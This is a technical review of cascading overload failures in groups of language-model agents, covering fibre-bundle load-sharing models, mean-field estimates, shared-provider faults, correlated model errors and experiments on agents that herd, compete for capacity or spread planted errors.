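Batool, Pál and colleagues (2022), in *Transition from localized to mean field behaviour of cascading failures*, started with a square grid of 160,000 fibres, each linked to its four nearest neighbours. They replaced a growing share of the links with random ones, keeping the average number of neighbours at four. They raised the load slowly, recorded the size of each cascade, and averaged over 2,000 samples for every setting.

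When strengths varied widely, rewiring fewer than about 1% of the links made almost no difference. Above that level, the network could bear more load and survive larger cascades. On the original grid, a cascade ten times larger was about 2,500 times rarer (an exponent of 3.4). On a fully random network, it was about 200 times rarer (an exponent of 2.3). Equal sharing gave a similar figure of 316 (an exponent of 2.5). The network survived the largest cascades when about 10% of the links were random.

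However, even the fully random network collapsed at a lower load than the mean-field calculation predicts. Each fibre had only four neighbours on average, so each neighbour still took on too much of the load when a fibre failed. The gap closed only as Batool and colleagues gave the fibres more neighbours, up to an average of 30. A network can therefore have the same kind of transition as equal sharing, but at a lower load.

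Before the collapse, the share of fibres surviving at each load followed the equal-sharing formula on every network tested. An operator could therefore see the mean-field estimate match every small failure so far and still lose the whole system at a load that was safe according to the estimate.

Rewiring helped less when the fibres were more alike. When the standard deviation of fibre strength was about 17% of the average, the improvement began when about 10% of links were random, instead of 1%. When the standard deviation was about 6%, the fully random network was weaker than the original grid. Random rewiring leaves some fibres with a single neighbour, and when one of those fibres fails, its neighbour's load doubles. If the strongest fibre is less than twice as strong as the weakest, that neighbour is certain to fail.

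Smaller groups meet this condition more easily because they contain fewer extreme values. The formula from Batool and colleagues gives a critical standard deviation of about 13% for 100 agents, compared with about 6% for 160,000. A hundred copies of one model could easily have a standard deviation below 13%. For such a group, random links do not remove the need to check that every agent has several backups.

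Sending part of the work further away can also reduce the risk. Pradhan and colleagues describe a chain in which a failed fibre passes a fixed share of its load to its neighbours and the rest to all survivors. When fibre strengths were evenly spread, the behaviour switched from local to mean-field once the local share fell below about 79%. In a grid where the extra load decreased with distance, the switch happened when it decreased more slowly than the inverse square of the distance.

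Sinha and colleagues found that adding dimensions also brings local sharing closer to equal sharing. They compared the two on grids with one to five dimensions, where each fibre has two more neighbours for every added dimension. The difference between the two load curves shrank in proportion to the number of dimensions raised to the power of −3.5. It was therefore about 11 times smaller on a flat, two-dimensional grid than in a one-dimensional chain, but it never disappeared.

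### Approximations that include the network

İrsoy and Yağan acknowledge that equal sharing ignores the network, and they study local sharing only through simulations. Several approximations fall between these two approaches.

The simplest adds the number of neighbours. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, use it for a model in which an agent fails once a certain share of its neighbours have failed. Let p_k be the share of agents with k neighbours, z the average number of neighbours, and F(1/k) the probability that one failed neighbour is enough to make an agent with k neighbours fail. Each failure then leads directly to an average of

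κ = (1/z) × sum over k of k × (k − 1) × p_k × F(1/k)

further failures. The factor k appears because a random link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent, and k − 1 counts the links along which the failure can continue. If every agent has four neighbours and F(1/4) is 0.3, κ is 0.9 and a single failure cannot start a large cascade in a very large network. If F(1/4) is 0.4, κ is 1.2 and it can.

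This is the network version of the feedback slope. For overload, F(1/k) would become the probability that one neighbour's share of the work is too much. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal caution that κ shows only whether large cascades are possible, not how likely they are or how far they spread.

Lehmann and Bernasconi estimate the chance of total breakdown in a model where a failed unit's load passes to a random set of others. Each unit can carry a fixed percentage more than its starting load. The chance rose abruptly as the average number of receivers fell below a critical value, especially when units had little spare capacity.

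They also found that the chance of a first failure causing no others is a poor guide to stability. With 50% spare capacity, about 43% of first failures caused no others for any average number of receivers from two upwards, but the chance of total breakdown varied greatly over the same range.

The approximation has two limits that matter for agents. It ignores the extra load that survivors have already taken on, so it underestimated the risk near the transition in simulations of 2,000 units. It also predicts that breakdown becomes rare again as the average number of receivers approaches one, but the number is drawn at random, and about 37% of the time no unit receives the load. A dispatcher that always hands the work to one backup would not get this reduction in risk.

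*A framework for cascade size calculations on random networks* (Burkholz and Schweitzer, 2017) tracks the load that a random agent accumulates by adding up what each of its neighbours might have passed to it. In each round, the method updates the full probability distribution of that extra load, including how many survivors shared each failed neighbour's work. This gives the average failure fraction at every stage of the cascade.

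The method takes as inputs the distributions of neighbour numbers, starting loads and capacities, and any tendency of well-connected agents to link to one another. It is exact for an infinitely large random network. It matched the average of 500 simulated networks of 100,000 units each, including the sudden jumps, and usually took less than a minute, while simulations often took hours. It also showed that well-connected units tend to fail early because more neighbours can pass them work, while the more numerous units with few neighbours fail later.

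The method treats an agent's neighbours as independent, which is reasonable if the network looks like a tree around each agent. This assumption does not hold when three agents back one another up. If A fails, B and C each receive some of its work. If B then fails too, C receives B's load, including work that came from A, but the method would treat the loads from A and B as unrelated. Burkholz and Schweitzer state that it cannot handle such clusters or models that reroute load along shortest paths.

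Research on other kinds of spreading suggests how much loops matter. *Message passing for epidemiological interventions on networks with loops* (2025) estimates that the error from a loop shrinks exponentially with its length. If each link transmits an infection with probability 0.3, a loop of three links (a triangle) has a weight of 0.027 and one of ten links has a weight of about 0.000006. A few long loops add little error, but many triangles can make the predictions badly wrong. Very well-connected units can create many short loops, which, according to *Heterogeneous message passing for heterogeneous networks* (2023), makes the calculation slower and less accurate.

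*Ensemble-level loopy message passing with generalized-edge closure for percolation* (2026) corrects for loops, which improves estimates of the transition in highly clustered networks. It also offers a way to check in advance whether the approximation will be reliable. The method deals with whether a network stays connected, so an assessor would have to adapt it to overload.

| Method | What the assessor needs | Where it breaks down |
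|---|---|---|
| Mean-field estimate | loads and capacities | work goes to only a few agents |
| Equations with neighbour numbers | also the distribution of neighbour numbers | short loops; load that builds up on survivors |
| Tree-based method of Burkholz and Schweitzer | also any pattern in which agents link to which | clusters and short loops; small networks |
| Simulation | the actual map of who takes over from whom | errors in the map or the capacities; too many combinations to test |

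The first three methods give results for a typical large network, but a team of twenty agents has one particular network, often with many triangles, that an assessor can simulate directly.

### Which first failure matters

Under local sharing, which agent crashes first can determine whether a cascade occurs, but it makes little difference under equal sharing with equal loads.

Tessone and colleagues derived a simple condition for stability. Suppose every agent has K neighbours and a safety margin m, which is its spare capacity as a share of its capacity. A cascade can die out only if

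K × m ≥ 1

In the ring of a hundred agents, K is 2 and m is 0.4 / 1.4, or 0.286. Their product is 0.57, so the ring is unstable. An operator can fix this by adding neighbours or spare capacity, whichever is cheaper.

The condition assumes that the first agent fails from overload, so its load is at least equal to its capacity. An agent that crashes at its normal load passes on less work, and its neighbours need slightly less capacity to survive. For identical agents with a normal load of 1, the minimum capacities are:

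| Neighbours per agent | After a crash at normal load | After an overload failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Even when the condition holds, some agents may be able to bring down the whole system. Tessone and colleagues call these agents systemically important, and calculate their share by assuming that one further failure among the neighbours is enough to start a full cascade. If each agent has four neighbours, capacities are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and all agents work at the same percentage of capacity, the researchers' formula gives a share of 60% when the safety margin is 30%. The share falls to 30% with a margin of 40%, and to zero with a margin of 50%.

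In this model, the largest agents are the most dangerous because they have the most work to pass on. Every agent has the same number of neighbours, and position has no effect. On a real network, size is a much worse guide to which agents are dangerous.

In *Limits of Predictability of Cascading Overload Failures in Spatially-Embedded Networks*, Moussawi, Derzsy and colleagues (2017) simulated the 2002 European power grid, which had 1,254 stations and 1,812 lines. Neither a station's load nor its number of links predicted how much damage its failure would cause. Removing the most damaging station did more harm than removing the four most heavily loaded ones together.

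Small changes in which stations failed first also had large effects. In repeated trials, removing nine of the 12 stations in an area about 120 kilometres in radius caused either no cascade or one that left only 30 to 60% of the grid connected, depending on which nine were removed. The failures sometimes skipped nearby stations and reappeared far away.

Protecting a grid against the failure of any one station did not always prevent cascades when several failed together. Moussawi and colleagues simulated two ways of distributing the same total capacity. The first gave each station enough to survive the loss of any other station, plus 10%. The second gave every station a uniform margin of about 59% above its normal load. When nine nearby stations failed, the first design led to a cascade in about half of the simulations and the second in fewer than a quarter. When the nine failed stations were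 scattered across the whole grid, the first design did better.

After some outliers were removed, the damage from single failures helped predict the damage from several at once, but the correlation weakened considerably as the number of initial failures rose from two to nine. In this model, current spreads through every available path, so the results may not apply exactly to agents that hand work only to their neighbours. They are still a good reason to test combinations of failures directly.

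### Checking a network by simulation

An assessor can check the effect of the network in four steps.

1. **Map who takes over from whom.** Configuration files are a starting point, but stopping each agent briefly in a test shows where its work really goes. The map should include second and third backups, and the share of the work each receives.
2. **Simulate every single failure.** Remove each agent in turn and run the cascade until it stops, with many random draws if only the distribution of capacities is known.
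3. **Simulate many multiple failures.** Include agents that share a backup, since their work can arrive in the same place.
4. **Compare the worst cases with the mean-field estimate** for the same number of initial failures.

The simulation has to reassign work in the same order as the real system. Sinha and colleagues give an example of a chain in which every unit starts with a load of 1 and two neighbouring units fail. If the load moves one failure at a time, the survivors on either side end up with 1.75 and 2.25, and which of them has more depends on which unit failed first. Sinha and colleagues consider this dependence on history unphysical, so they give both survivors a load of 2. But a dispatcher that handles crashes one by one may well produce loads that depend on the order of the crashes.

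Each simulation is quick. *TANGCO* (2026) explains that under local sharing a unit fails at most once, so the program redistributes load along each link only once. For 100 agents, a computer can simulate all 100 single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. There are about 3.9 million sets of four, and the number grows rapidly as the sets get larger.

For larger sets, Moussawi and colleagues used a greedy search. They found the most damaging single station, then kept adding the station that did the most further damage until they had four. Choosing four agents from 100 this way takes only 394 runs. On the European grid, the four stations it found left a connected piece of only about 10% of the network, while about 85% of random sets of four caused no cascade. A greedy search can miss the worst set, so its result is a lower limit on the worst case.

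A quick calculation can identify some dangerous combinations of failures without a simulation. In *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks*, Pratap and Hans (2026) prove that the neighbours of several failed units can absorb all of their load if and only if, for every subset of the failed units, the subset's combined load is no greater than the combined spare capacity of the survivors linked to at least one unit in that subset.

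Suppose agents A and B each have 10 tasks. A's backups are C and D, B's are D and E, and each backup has room for 6 more tasks. If only A or only B fails, its two backups can take all 10 tasks, because together they have room for 12. If both fail, 20 tasks must move but the three backups have room for only 18, so no routing rule can place them all. Even when the backups have enough room, safety is not guaranteed, because the actual rule may still send too much work to one agent.

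The ring shows why testing single failures is not enough. Suppose each of the hundred agents now has four backups, the nearest two on each side, and the capacity is still 1.4. Any single crash raises the load on four neighbours to 1.25, so the ring passes all 100 single-crash tests. K × m is 1.14, which satisfies the stability condition. But two agents no more than four places apart share at least one backup. If they crash together, any backup they share receives too much work and fails, and the cascade spreads round the whole ring.

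This happens for 400 of the 4,950 pairs, so if two random agents crash, there is an 8% chance of losing all hundred, and the average loss is about 10 agents. For this ring, the mean-field estimate of two is too low even as an average, and an operator who needs a worst-case limit for two crashes would have to set it at 100%.

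## When agents share a model, a provider or a surge in demand

The binomial bound assumes that the agents' capacities are independent, but agents that call the same model through the same provider all slow down when the provider does. A shared cause is an event or dependency that changes the load or capacity of many agents at once, such as a provider fault, a faulty model update or a surge in demand.

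Suppose capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each agent starts with a load of 0.16. Conditions are normal 95% of the time, and the mean-field estimate is then that 20% of agents fail. In the other 5%, a provider fault halves every capacity. Only the ratio of load to capacity matters, so the fault has the same effect as doubling the load to 0.32. This is above the transition at 0.25, so every agent fails.

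An assessor who averages the load first gets a mean load of 0.168 and a mean-field loss estimate of 21%. The true average loss is 24% (0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 100%). The two loss figures differ by only three percentage points, but the group has a 5% chance of losing every agent.

The 21% would be correct for a large group if each agent independently had a 5% chance of halved capacity. About 5% of the agents would then be at half capacity at any time, and the others could absorb the extra work. For 1,000 such agents, the chance of losing more than 59% is under one in a billion, by the binomial bound. If a shared fault halves every agent's capacity at once, the chance is 5%. Tests of single agents on random days would give the same distribution of capacities in both cases, so an assessor could not use them to distinguish the two.

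The variance of the failure fraction is the average variance within each state (normal or fault) plus the variance between the states' average losses. Only the first term shrinks as the group grows.

| Number of agents | Standard deviation from differences between agents | Standard deviation from the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.17 |

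The exact formula gives a group of five a 5.4% chance of total failure, close to the 5% for a group of 10,000. For the group of five, 3.2 percentage points of that come from unlucky capacities in normal times. The larger group almost never fails that way, and its 5% comes entirely from the fault.

### One estimate for each state

Analysts can account for a shared cause by computing the mean-field estimate separately for each of its states, then weighting the results by how often each state occurs. Within a state, the remaining differences between agents may be close to independent, so the variance formula and the binomial bound can apply again.

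Suppose the same group also faces a 50% surge in demand for 10% of the time:

| State | Share of time | Equivalent load | Mean-field estimate | Approximate chance of total failure, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85% | 0.16 | 20% | almost 0 |
| Demand surge | 10% | 0.24 | 40% | 17% |
| Provider fault | 5% | 0.32 | 100% | 99% |

The weighted estimate is 26%. A group of 100 agents has a nearly 7% chance of total failure, and a much larger group has a 5% chance. Adding agents removes the risk during the surge, when the load is just below the transition, but not the risk during the fault.

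Surges and faults may also coincide, for instance because users retry failed requests. The assessor should then add a state in which both occur and estimate its probability directly, because multiplying the two separate probabilities would underestimate it.

Lenders face the same problem with large loan portfolios. Individual misfortunes largely average out over thousands of borrowers, but a recession raises every borrower's chance of default at the same time. A lender can estimate the share of defaults in each state of the economy and weight each estimate by the probability of that state, just as an assessor can for agents.

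### How alike are language models' failures?

Most measurements of similarity between models concern wrong answers rather than overload. They still matter if an operator removes agents for poor work, because the operator could then remove many agents at once after a difficult batch of tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

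The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied how much two agents had in common. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 retail and finance tasks through teams of two. When both agents used the same Mistral model, one failed 39% of tasks and the other 37%. Both failed on 36% of tasks, compared with the 15% expected if their failures were independent. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%.

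The second agent received the first agent's work, so it may have inherited some failures. But the figure was still 83% in a smaller test where the agents never saw one another's output. Giving one agent a different model weakened the association in every team layout. Using a model from a different company did not reliably weaken it further.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this kind of overlap as an effective number of independent agents. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents' failures, N agents are worth

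N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, and ρ was 0.39. The nine were therefore worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of equally similar judges could be worth more than 2.6.

In the 5% example, the correlation between two agents' failures is only 0.17, so a group of any size is equivalent to at most six independent agents. This equivalence gives the right standard deviation but badly underestimates the chance that all the agents fail together. Six independent agents that each failed 24% of the time would all fail together about once in 5,000 tries, compared with once in 20 in the example.

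Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all of them fail together. In Chen's test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model was wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard one-factor statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs but increasingly too low as Chen added models.

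Chen explains the gap by saying that, as in the 5% example, every model fails on some questions and the models fail independently on the rest. How often every model fails depends on the kind of work. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none on which every model failed. When 79 such questions were open-ended, every model failed on 10. An assessor therefore cannot use the 5.2% from a maths test as the probability of a shared fault in a claims office.

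### Agents that compete for limited capacity

Experiments on shared resources resemble overload more closely. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments with 154 agent instances in total. In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply only one or two units. They knew the limit and saw recent demand, but could not communicate.

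Their benchmark was random choice. If three agents share one unit and each requests it a third of the time, demand averages exactly one unit and exceeds the limit in 25.9% of rounds. With agents built on larger language models, the overload rate depended heavily on the personality in the prompt:

| Prompt given to all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
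| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

When four agents share two units and choose at random, they overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds. Agents on smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and agents on larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson warn that prompts and other settings also differed between the runs, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

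They attribute the overloads partly to agents that reason alike and therefore make requests at the same time. But in the groups with identical prompts, the agents' requests were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three agents that each independently made requests 80% of the time would cause overload in 90% of rounds, so a shared tendency to make frequent requests is enough to explain the optimists' result. An operator can see that tendency in the average load. Correlation is harder to spot because a pairwise correlation of ρ among N agents multiplies the variance of demand by 1 + (N − 1) × ρ but can leave the average unchanged.

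Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that ran very small, older models and shared a resource. Groups whose agents used diverse models and learned from results overloaded the resource more often than a simple baseline when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but almost never overloaded it when it could serve more than about half.

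Johnson concludes that operators should use identical, cheap agents when capacity is scarce. However, the baseline agents made independent random requests at a rate that exactly matched capacity, so the result is better evidence for well-calibrated randomness than for identical agents. In Johnson's calculations, identical models that learned from results did worst of all under scarcity, because they could all make the same choice at once.

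Agents that behave alike can also leave capacity unused. In October 2026, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari) tested agents that each had to finish one job on either of two simulated servers. In the main comparison, nine jobs and one round remained. Server A, which had just recovered from a fault, could process six jobs, and server B could process two. Every agent saw a correct record of a successful request to A.

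Four of the five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sent almost every request to A. A finished about six jobs and turned away three agents, while B stood idle. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs on average. Nine agents choosing a server at random, with the best probability of picking each one, would have finished 7.4 on average.

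Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt, with no instruction on how to use it. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Across the whole experiment, both arrangements used exactly the same prompts.

| Model | Jobs finished, same number | Jobs finished, different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.5 | 7.3 |

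Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions with shared numbers and in 158 with different ones. Its average behaviour barely changed, so the gain came from making the agents' choices less alike within each group. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever its number.

An earlier run from the same study more closely resembles a cascade. Both servers worked throughout, and the agents could see how many requests each had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, 16 agents running GPT-6 Luna first chose A, and the ten that A rejected then all moved to B, which could process only two. The simulated server rejected the other eight. If a real server had crashed under that load, five times its capacity, all ten jobs would have had to go elsewhere.

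### What a second model or provider can fix

A second provider protects against a provider fault only if the group can carry the load while one of the two is down. Suppose half the agents in the 5% example use one provider and half use another, each with its own independent 5% chance of a fault that halves its agents' capacities. All the agents still share work equally. For a very large group, the chances of total failure are:

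| Starting load | One provider | Two providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.18 | 5% | 9.75% |

At a load of 0.16, a fault at one provider raises the estimated loss to 40%, and the group collapses only if both providers have faults. Above a load of about 0.167, a fault at either provider brings down every agent, so at 0.18 the second provider nearly doubles the risk. Even at 0.16, a smaller group gains less from the second provider, because a loss of 40% leaves it close to the transition. A group of 100 agents has about a 1.8% chance of total failure at that load.

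Two different models from one provider may still fail in the same outage, and so may two companies that rent the same data centre. Using a different model helps somewhat with wrong answers, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found, but that model's own failure rate matters too. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs from 15 open models by reading true-or-false judgements from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from one family (0.36), but both models in a different-family pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the judgements, the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

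Neither kind of diversity reduces a surge in demand. If all the agents react to the same status page, different models may also make the same choice, as four of the five did in the server experiment.

### Estimating a shared cause from a few incidents

The assessor can first work out how severe a shared fault must be to reach the transition. At a load of 0.16, a 36% fall in every capacity raises the equivalent load to 0.25, where the transition occurs. The assessor then needs the probability of a fault that removes more than 36% of capacity. A load test with deliberately reduced capacity can check the threshold, but only a record of incidents can show how often such faults happen.

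That record needs to include the length of time it covers as well as the number of faults. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incidents without a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation, do not give a rate. Two severe faults in 52 weeks suggest a rate of 3.8% of weeks. If weeks are independent, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 13%. If each week in the example is either normal or faulty, the average loss could then be between 20% and 31%. Even with no severe faults in a year, the true rate could be over 5% of weeks.

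A fault that stops forty agents counts as only one incident. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, where they tested three models on nine chemicals, ten times each. They had 267 usable results, but the repeats were so alike that the effective number of observations could have been as low as nine.

When the failure record is too short to separate shared failures from independent ones, Tunctürk and colleagues attribute a fraction of the most reliable agent's failures to a shared cause and vary that fraction from 0 to 1. For example, if the most reliable agent is down in 4% of weeks, the shared cause takes down the whole group in 1% of weeks if it accounts for a quarter of those failures, and in 4% if it accounts for all of them. In their three-model vote, the choice of fraction made little difference because the two weaker models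 often failed anyway. In a cascade, the probability of a shared failure adds directly to the chance of losing every agent.

Fitting a standard one-factor model to the correlations between pairs of agents is riskier, even with plenty of data. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components whose failures matched such a model in every pair but not as a group of three. The model's lower limit on reliability should have held in 95% of trials. It held in 36% of trials with 250 observations and in 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Recording what share of the agents failed in each incident is safer because it measures large joint failures directly.

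## Testing mean-field predictions on language-model agents

Several research groups have compared mean-field predictions with the behaviour of populations of language-model agents that share posts, settle on a common word or repeat an error. These experiments can show whether tests of single agents predict what a group does, but they cannot show whether the overload estimates are right, because a failed agent's work never moves to other agents.

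### Predicting a cascade from single-agent tests

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) is the closest direct test. It simulates a social network of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small open model. A random fraction of the agents first shares a post. Each of the others is told how many of the accounts it follows have shared the post, then decides whether to share it too. An agent that declines gets another chance whenever more of the accounts it follows share the post, and the cascade ends when a round has no new sharers.

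Two of the four political posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about gun rights. Two of the three networks had random links, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with an average of five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts and a few had far more, up to 155. For almost every combination of post and network, Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting fractions between 2% and 26%.

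To predict the results, they first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post when asked once, after m of them have shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each pair of m and k, or about two million times per post. Because an agent may face the question several times, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is higher:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

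For example, if f is 0.2 for the first contact and 0.5 for the second, 60% of such agents have shared by the time two contacts have.

F does the same job as the distribution of capacities in the overload equations. Baumann and Starnini used it in a tree-based calculation, similar to the one by Burkholz and Schweitzer. Let r be the starting fraction and q the probability that a random link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

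q = r + (1 − r) × A(q)

where A(q) is the average of F over the agents that a random link might reach, if each of their other contacts has shared with probability q. As with equal sharing, the cascade stops at the smallest solution.

The formula for F also matters for load tests. Suppose an agent has an independent 10% chance of failing at each of three load levels. It fails 10% of the time if an assessor starts it afresh at the third level, but 27% of the time if a cascade takes it through all three. An assessor should therefore raise the load in steps.

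On all three networks, the predictions matched the average spread of each post and the starting fraction at which a small cascade became a very large one, although two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini had expected this agreement. Their agents had no memory and responded only to the post, m and k, so the measurements described them completely. An agent with a queue of half-finished tasks is much harder to describe, and a few hundred short queries might miss something that affects its behaviour.

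### Why the number of contacts matters

Whether these agents shared a post depended on more than the fraction of their contacts that had shared it, contrary to what many threshold models assume. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had.

Baumann and Starnini tested the effect of ignoring this difference by giving every agent the same average response. On the network with a few very well-connected agents, they then predicted that a post would take over from a starting fraction of 1% or less. With the full measurements, the required fraction was between 4% and 13%. The average was misleading because it weighted each number of contacts equally, regardless of how many agents had that number. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but accounted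 for 94% of the average.

Better weights reduced the mean error in the predicted spread from 14 percentage points to about 8 across all posts and networks. No fixed safety factor would have corrected the remaining error, because the predictions could be too high or too low. On the sparsest network, the gun-rights post jumped from a starting fraction of 1.6% of agents to about 73%, and the prediction based on the average response missed this cascade entirely.

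A similar error could occur with overload. An agent may handle ten extra tasks from one failed agent more easily than one task from each of ten failed agents, because tasks from different agents may come with different instructions and histories. An assessor who measures only the failure rate at a given total load would treat the two cases as identical.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found one reason the number of contacts can matter. GPT-4o became worse at recognising a narrow majority as the list of opinions in its prompt grew longer. When Itkin added the totals to the prompt, the effect disappeared. But Baumann and Starnini's agents always saw the totals, and the number of contacts still changed their decisions, so counting errors cannot be the whole explanation.

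### How much single runs vary

Theory and experiment agree in their averages. Baumann and Starnini report a median standard error of 0.001 for the average of 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.01 between single runs. Near the jumps, where they write that single runs "either ignite or not", the standard error reached 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. The largest possible standard deviation for a fraction between 0 and 1 is 0.5, when half the runs end at 0 and half at 1.

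One hundred runs also give little information about rare outcomes. If none of them produces a large cascade, the true probability of one could still be as high as 3% per run, at 95% confidence.

In some settings the variation is the main result. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how often others had recommended each song, runaway cascades made the results extreme and unpredictable, and popularity drifted further from the songs' own appeal.

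Group size affects how much results vary between runs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a naming game. In each round, two random agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. Flint and colleagues measured the probability that each of four models chooses each word, given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes.

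Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word, as the mean-field equations predict. In small groups, chance in the first few rounds could decide the outcome. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favoured word won 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and 72%, 98% and 100% at successively larger sizes.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so there is no general rule for how large a group must be before the average is reliable. A pilot with a few agents can also mislead. For one pair of words, single Llama agents favoured one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

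### When cheap stand-ins can replace agents

Running thousands of language-model agents hundreds of times is expensive, so Itkin replaced each agent with a formula with two to twelve parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's decisions. The queries for the whole study cost a few dollars, and the simulations ran on a laptop.

When all the agents responded to the same signal, such as the inflation rate in a simulated economy, the error of a single average formula shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. The error stopped shrinking as the group grew if each community of agents saw a different signal. Equal load sharing resembles the first case because every surviving agent has the same load.

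Private errors in what each agent saw usually averaged out, but not when the response was strongly curved. In one test, agents decided how much to spend and whether to work. The spending response was nearly linear, and its error kept shrinking as the group grew. The work response was curved, and its error stayed at about 0.018 for every group size from 100 to 3,200. This persistent error comes from Jensen's inequality, which also makes the average loss differ from the mean-field estimate. If a dispatcher gives agents randomly uneven loads, adding agents will not remove the error caused by using the average load.

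Itkin also shows how a simulation can appear to confirm a theory by accident. A well-known simulated economy reproduced the expected link between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin made agents choose at random whether to work, the correlation was stronger, at −0.998, because output depended almost entirely on the number of workers. An overload experiment needs a similar control, because the load on each survivor rises as agents fail, regardless of how the agents behave.

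### A mean-field model of spreading errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, applied mean-field equations to cascades in which agents repeat one another's errors. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted an error in round t. Then

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × (1 − product over j of (1 − β × s_j(t)))

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the probability that one such agent passes on the error in a round, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it. While few agents have the error, it grows if

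β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is the table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, which measures how strongly the links feed back on themselves. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers.

To test the equations, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and tracked it for five rounds, running 20 trials for each of four team layouts. The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed averages. But each curve had two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only four points, so a close fit is weak evidence. When they fitted the equations to records of teams working on realistic tasks with a planted false claim, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

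The growth condition fails in one of the layouts that Xie and colleagues tested, a one-way chain in which each agent reads only the agent before it. The chain's spectral radius is 0, so the condition predicts that an error will not grow, but the codeword reached about 92% of the team by the last round. A chain has no loops in which an error could keep multiplying, but the error can still pass through every agent once. Work passed down a line of named backups could likewise reach every backup. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic rather than a guarantee.

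They also planted an error in teams of three or four agents built with six existing software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent adopted the error in every run. In the sixth, which linked four agents in a chain, an average of 89% of the agents adopted it, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

How far an error spreads may depend most on where it starts. In one team with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents, while an error that began with a worker reached 9.7% of them on average.

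### Experiments that reassign work

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show work from failed language-model agents overloading other agents until they fail too, although a few come close.

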